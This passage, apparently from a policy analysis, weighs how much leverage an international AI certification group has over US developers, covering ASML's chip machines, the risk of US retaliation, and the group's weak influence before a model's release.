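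Some members also control inputs to AI. The Dutch prime minister signed the call, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The certification scheme needs power over supplies, and in principle this gives the group some of it. But the Netherlands is very unlikely to use that power against the United States, a military ally whose companies supply important parts of those machines.

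A group that tried to exclude American models would face retaliation and might harm its own economy. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The group is more likely to succeed by setting conditions that developers can meet at moderate cost than by demanding that they stop a major release.

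An international body would have little influence before a model goes on sale, because it could not inspect training or order a pause without consent from both the company and the US government. A developer that kept its most dangerous model in California for its own research would have no foreign sales of that model to lose.
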